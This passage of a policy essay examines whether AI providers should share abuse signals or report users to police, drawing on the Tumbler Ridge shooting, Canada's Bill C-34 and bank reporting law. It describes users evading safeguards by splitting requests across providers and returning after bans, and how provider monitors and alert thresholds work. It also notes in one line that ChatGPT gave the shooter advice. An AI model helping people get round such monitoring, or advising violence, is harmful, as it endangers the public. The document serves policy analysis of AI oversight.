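Companies also publish what they find. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, whose activity revealed a well-resourced covert influence campaign. OpenAI cites a Chinese influence operator as an example of someone who used more than one company's model. But operators can read these reports too, so companies have to leave out the details that would make the operators easiest to recognise.

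None of these exchanges gives AI providers an equivalent of section 314(b). A provider that wants to ask a competitor about a particular user has no safe harbour designed for the purpose, so it has to consider privacy law, competition law and its contract with the user.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The case that most changed OpenAI's referral rules involved violent conversations rather than split or reworded requests. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a Canadian user's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic.

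OpenAI considered reporting the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. A human review found no "credible and imminent planning", as OpenAI's vice-president Ann O'Leary later put it, so the company banned the account and didn't contact the police.

On February 10, 2026, the same user, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of the victims were under 14. About 25 other people were injured, according to police figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI approached them only after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

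When the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account despite the ban. CP24 (2026) reported that she had got past a system meant to stop banned users from coming back.

On February 26, after a meeting with Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026) wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. She said OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would now report the account it had banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

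O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI had apparently begun loosening them before the attack. If it had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violent content, it might have reported this one in time. She doesn't mention such a check in the letter. When banks change their alert rules, they also have to decide whether to run the new rules on old data.

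Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. It would have given the police up to eight months' warning, and they could have combined the report with whatever they knew about the user and her access to guns. A banned user can open another account, but a report to the police identifies the person, so it remains useful even if the provider never finds the second account.

Hindsight also makes the decision whether to report an account look easier than it was. Suppose 1,000 accounts contained similar conversations and one of their owners went on to attack someone. Reporting all of them would expose 999 other people to a police inquiry. That might be justified for a threat of mass murder, since officers could make a brief check and close most cases. It would be harder to justify if the 1,000 people had only reworded questions that a model had refused.

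In March, British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, which will examine the role of AI, access to mental health care and how the attacker got her weapons (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). By July, the province was preparing to sue OpenAI (Weichel, *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says*, 2026). In September, its attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone could be held accountable for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

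In November, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) reported on the advice ChatGPT had given her. A provider that reports a user may therefore also disclose its own model's failures. That conflict of interest is another reason to include the model's replies in a referral and to have an outsider check which cases the provider decided not to report.

OpenAI added more limits in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which the user fixates on hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). This is a simple stateful rule because it counts warning signs across conversations.

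### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It covers large chatbot services as well as social media. If a user expresses an intention to hurt themselves or others, the chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help, according to the government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

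The bill as introduced doesn't itself order chatbot companies to report users to the police. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP about a risk of death or serious harm. Companies would have to describe any procedures they have for such cases and publish how often they notify the police, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and more for criminal offences.

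British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Luke Neilson, whose organisation is campaigning against the bill, argues in an *Epoch Times* article on its AI provisions that vague duties and large fines would push companies to send false positives to the police. The Department of Justice Canada's review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

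Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. By December 5, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The debate has mostly been about an age limit for social media and the definition of hate speech.

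Even a stronger version might not cover evasion, because the guidelines would concern people who may kill or seriously harm someone. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophic harm or a model that escapes its developer's control. That requirement doesn't cover a user who gets a forbidden answer in pieces and hasn't yet done anything with it.

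### Could sharing reveal a split task?

The best argument for sharing is that a user can divide a task between providers. Suppose someone splits a task into 12 parts and sends three to each of four providers. If each provider raises an alert at five suspicious requests, none of them will raise one. If they pooled their records, they would count 12 requests, which is enough for an alert.

To assess the requests together, the providers need to know that one person sent them. They could compare scrambled versions of email addresses or payment card numbers, but this would work only if the user registered everywhere with the same details. Otherwise, they could try to match the requests by meaning, but they would have to exchange either the text or its embeddings, which can reveal almost as much as the text itself.

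Pooling is also limited because four providers that shared everything would know only as much as one large provider that handled all the requests. Sun and colleagues' argument about unlinkable accounts would still apply. Unless the accounts had something in common, the combined records would be identical whether one person or 12 strangers had asked the questions.

Sharing between providers helps most against the groups that are already easiest to detect, such as distillers and resellers with thousands of accounts. These groups reuse payment cards, software and network addresses, which another company can search for in its own logs without receiving anyone's conversations. Banks do something similar under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, when a bank that already suspects a transaction asks another bank about it.

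A shared list of suspected people would be more dangerous. Suppose four providers each wrongly flag 1% of their innocent users, and their errors are independent. Someone who uses all four has a

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

chance of ending up on the shared list. If every company bans the people on it, the user loses four services because of one company's mistake.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. If it had warned other companies about those 42,000 accounts, it would have had to send corrections, and the other companies would have had to act on them. Singapore's regulator expects banks to make their own assessment before dropping a customer whom another bank has flagged, and AI companies should do the same.

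Competition law also favours sharing technical signs over sharing lists of people. In 2014, the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. An agreement between competitors on which customers to refuse is harder to defend, especially if those customers include start-ups that use one company's model to build a rival product. A law modelled on section 314(b) could protect the sharing of specified technical signs while leaving each company to decide independently whether to ban an account.

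### Would a duty to report produce useful reports?

Supporters of a reporting duty can argue that a provider shouldn't judge a threat alone. The Florida case supports them, because OpenAI had the man's plans but only the police could connect those plans with the threats his former girlfriend had received. A duty would also apply to companies that would rather say nothing and keep a paying customer, and a safe harbour would protect companies that report.

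Reporting to the authorities would work less well for evasion of AI safeguards than for money laundering, because evasion is not an agreed offence. A bank can describe deposits that may break a specific law, and courts have spent decades working out what proves the necessary intent. Splitting up a request to an AI model usually breaks only the provider's terms. Police who received a report of it would have to look for some other crime, such as an attempt to make a weapon or break into a computer.

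The authorities would also need experts to read the reports. FinCEN exists to collect financial reports, and NCMEC has staff who recognise abuse imagery. A local police officer who was given 40 questions about proteins that a virologist had asked an AI couldn't tell whether together they suggested a threat. The government could set up a specialist office for biology and cyberattacks, but it could handle only a limited number of cases.

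The number of reports could grow quickly if companies reported accounts defensively, to avoid being penalized for missing one. At its rate in early 2026, Anthropic would ban about 22.8 million accounts in a year, nearly five times the number of SARs that all US financial institutions filed in fiscal year 2025. Many of these bans may concern spam or users in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so a sensible law wouldn't cover them. The specialists would receive hundreds of reports or millions, depending on which accounts the law covered.

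Fines would push companies to file more reports, as they do with banks. If a law fined companies 3% of worldwide revenue for failing to report, a company with revenue of $20 billion would face a $600 million fine. If a report cost $300, the company would save money by filing whenever it estimated the chance of being fined for not filing at more than one in two million.

A lawmaker could limit this by punishing only a company's failure to run a reasonable system, not individual wrong decisions. The law could also restrict the reporting duty to a few very dangerous subjects and require a person to explain in each report what harm they suspect.

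Privacy law would need changes too. In the US, the Stored Communications Act restricts when many online services may voluntarily give the government the content of people's messages. It makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but suspected evasion is rarely that urgent. A law requiring providers to report suspicious accounts would have to specify which conversations they may hand over and how long the authorities may keep them.

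### Learning whether reports were useful

Banks have spent decades filing suspicious activity reports without regularly hearing which ones helped. Congress tried to change this in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which requires FinCEN to periodically give institutions summary information about reports that proved useful, but only "to the extent practicable". Investigators may not want to reveal an open case, and a bank might treat a customer differently if it knew the police were interested.

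AI providers have started with the same problem. Rijo notes that OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim that referrals help disrupt violent plots. The public doesn't know the results of about 200 other referrals from the same quarter, and OpenAI may not know many of them either. Without results, its reviewers can't learn which signs separate a real threat from an angry user. Software trained on the reviewers' decisions would repeat their mistakes, as can happen at banks.

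The police could report back on a random sample of referrals rather than every one. Suppose a provider made 200 referrals in a quarter, and the police chose 50 at random and said a year later whether each had been useful. If five had been, the provider could estimate that about 10% of its referrals were useful, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 21%. Repeating this every quarter would narrow the range and show whether changing its referral criteria had helped.

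This wouldn't measure the threats the provider never reported. The police could find some of those by checking, after a serious attack, whether the attacker had used an AI service and asking the company what its monitors had flagged. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI made this check itself after the attack and found its earlier decision not to report and the account it had missed.
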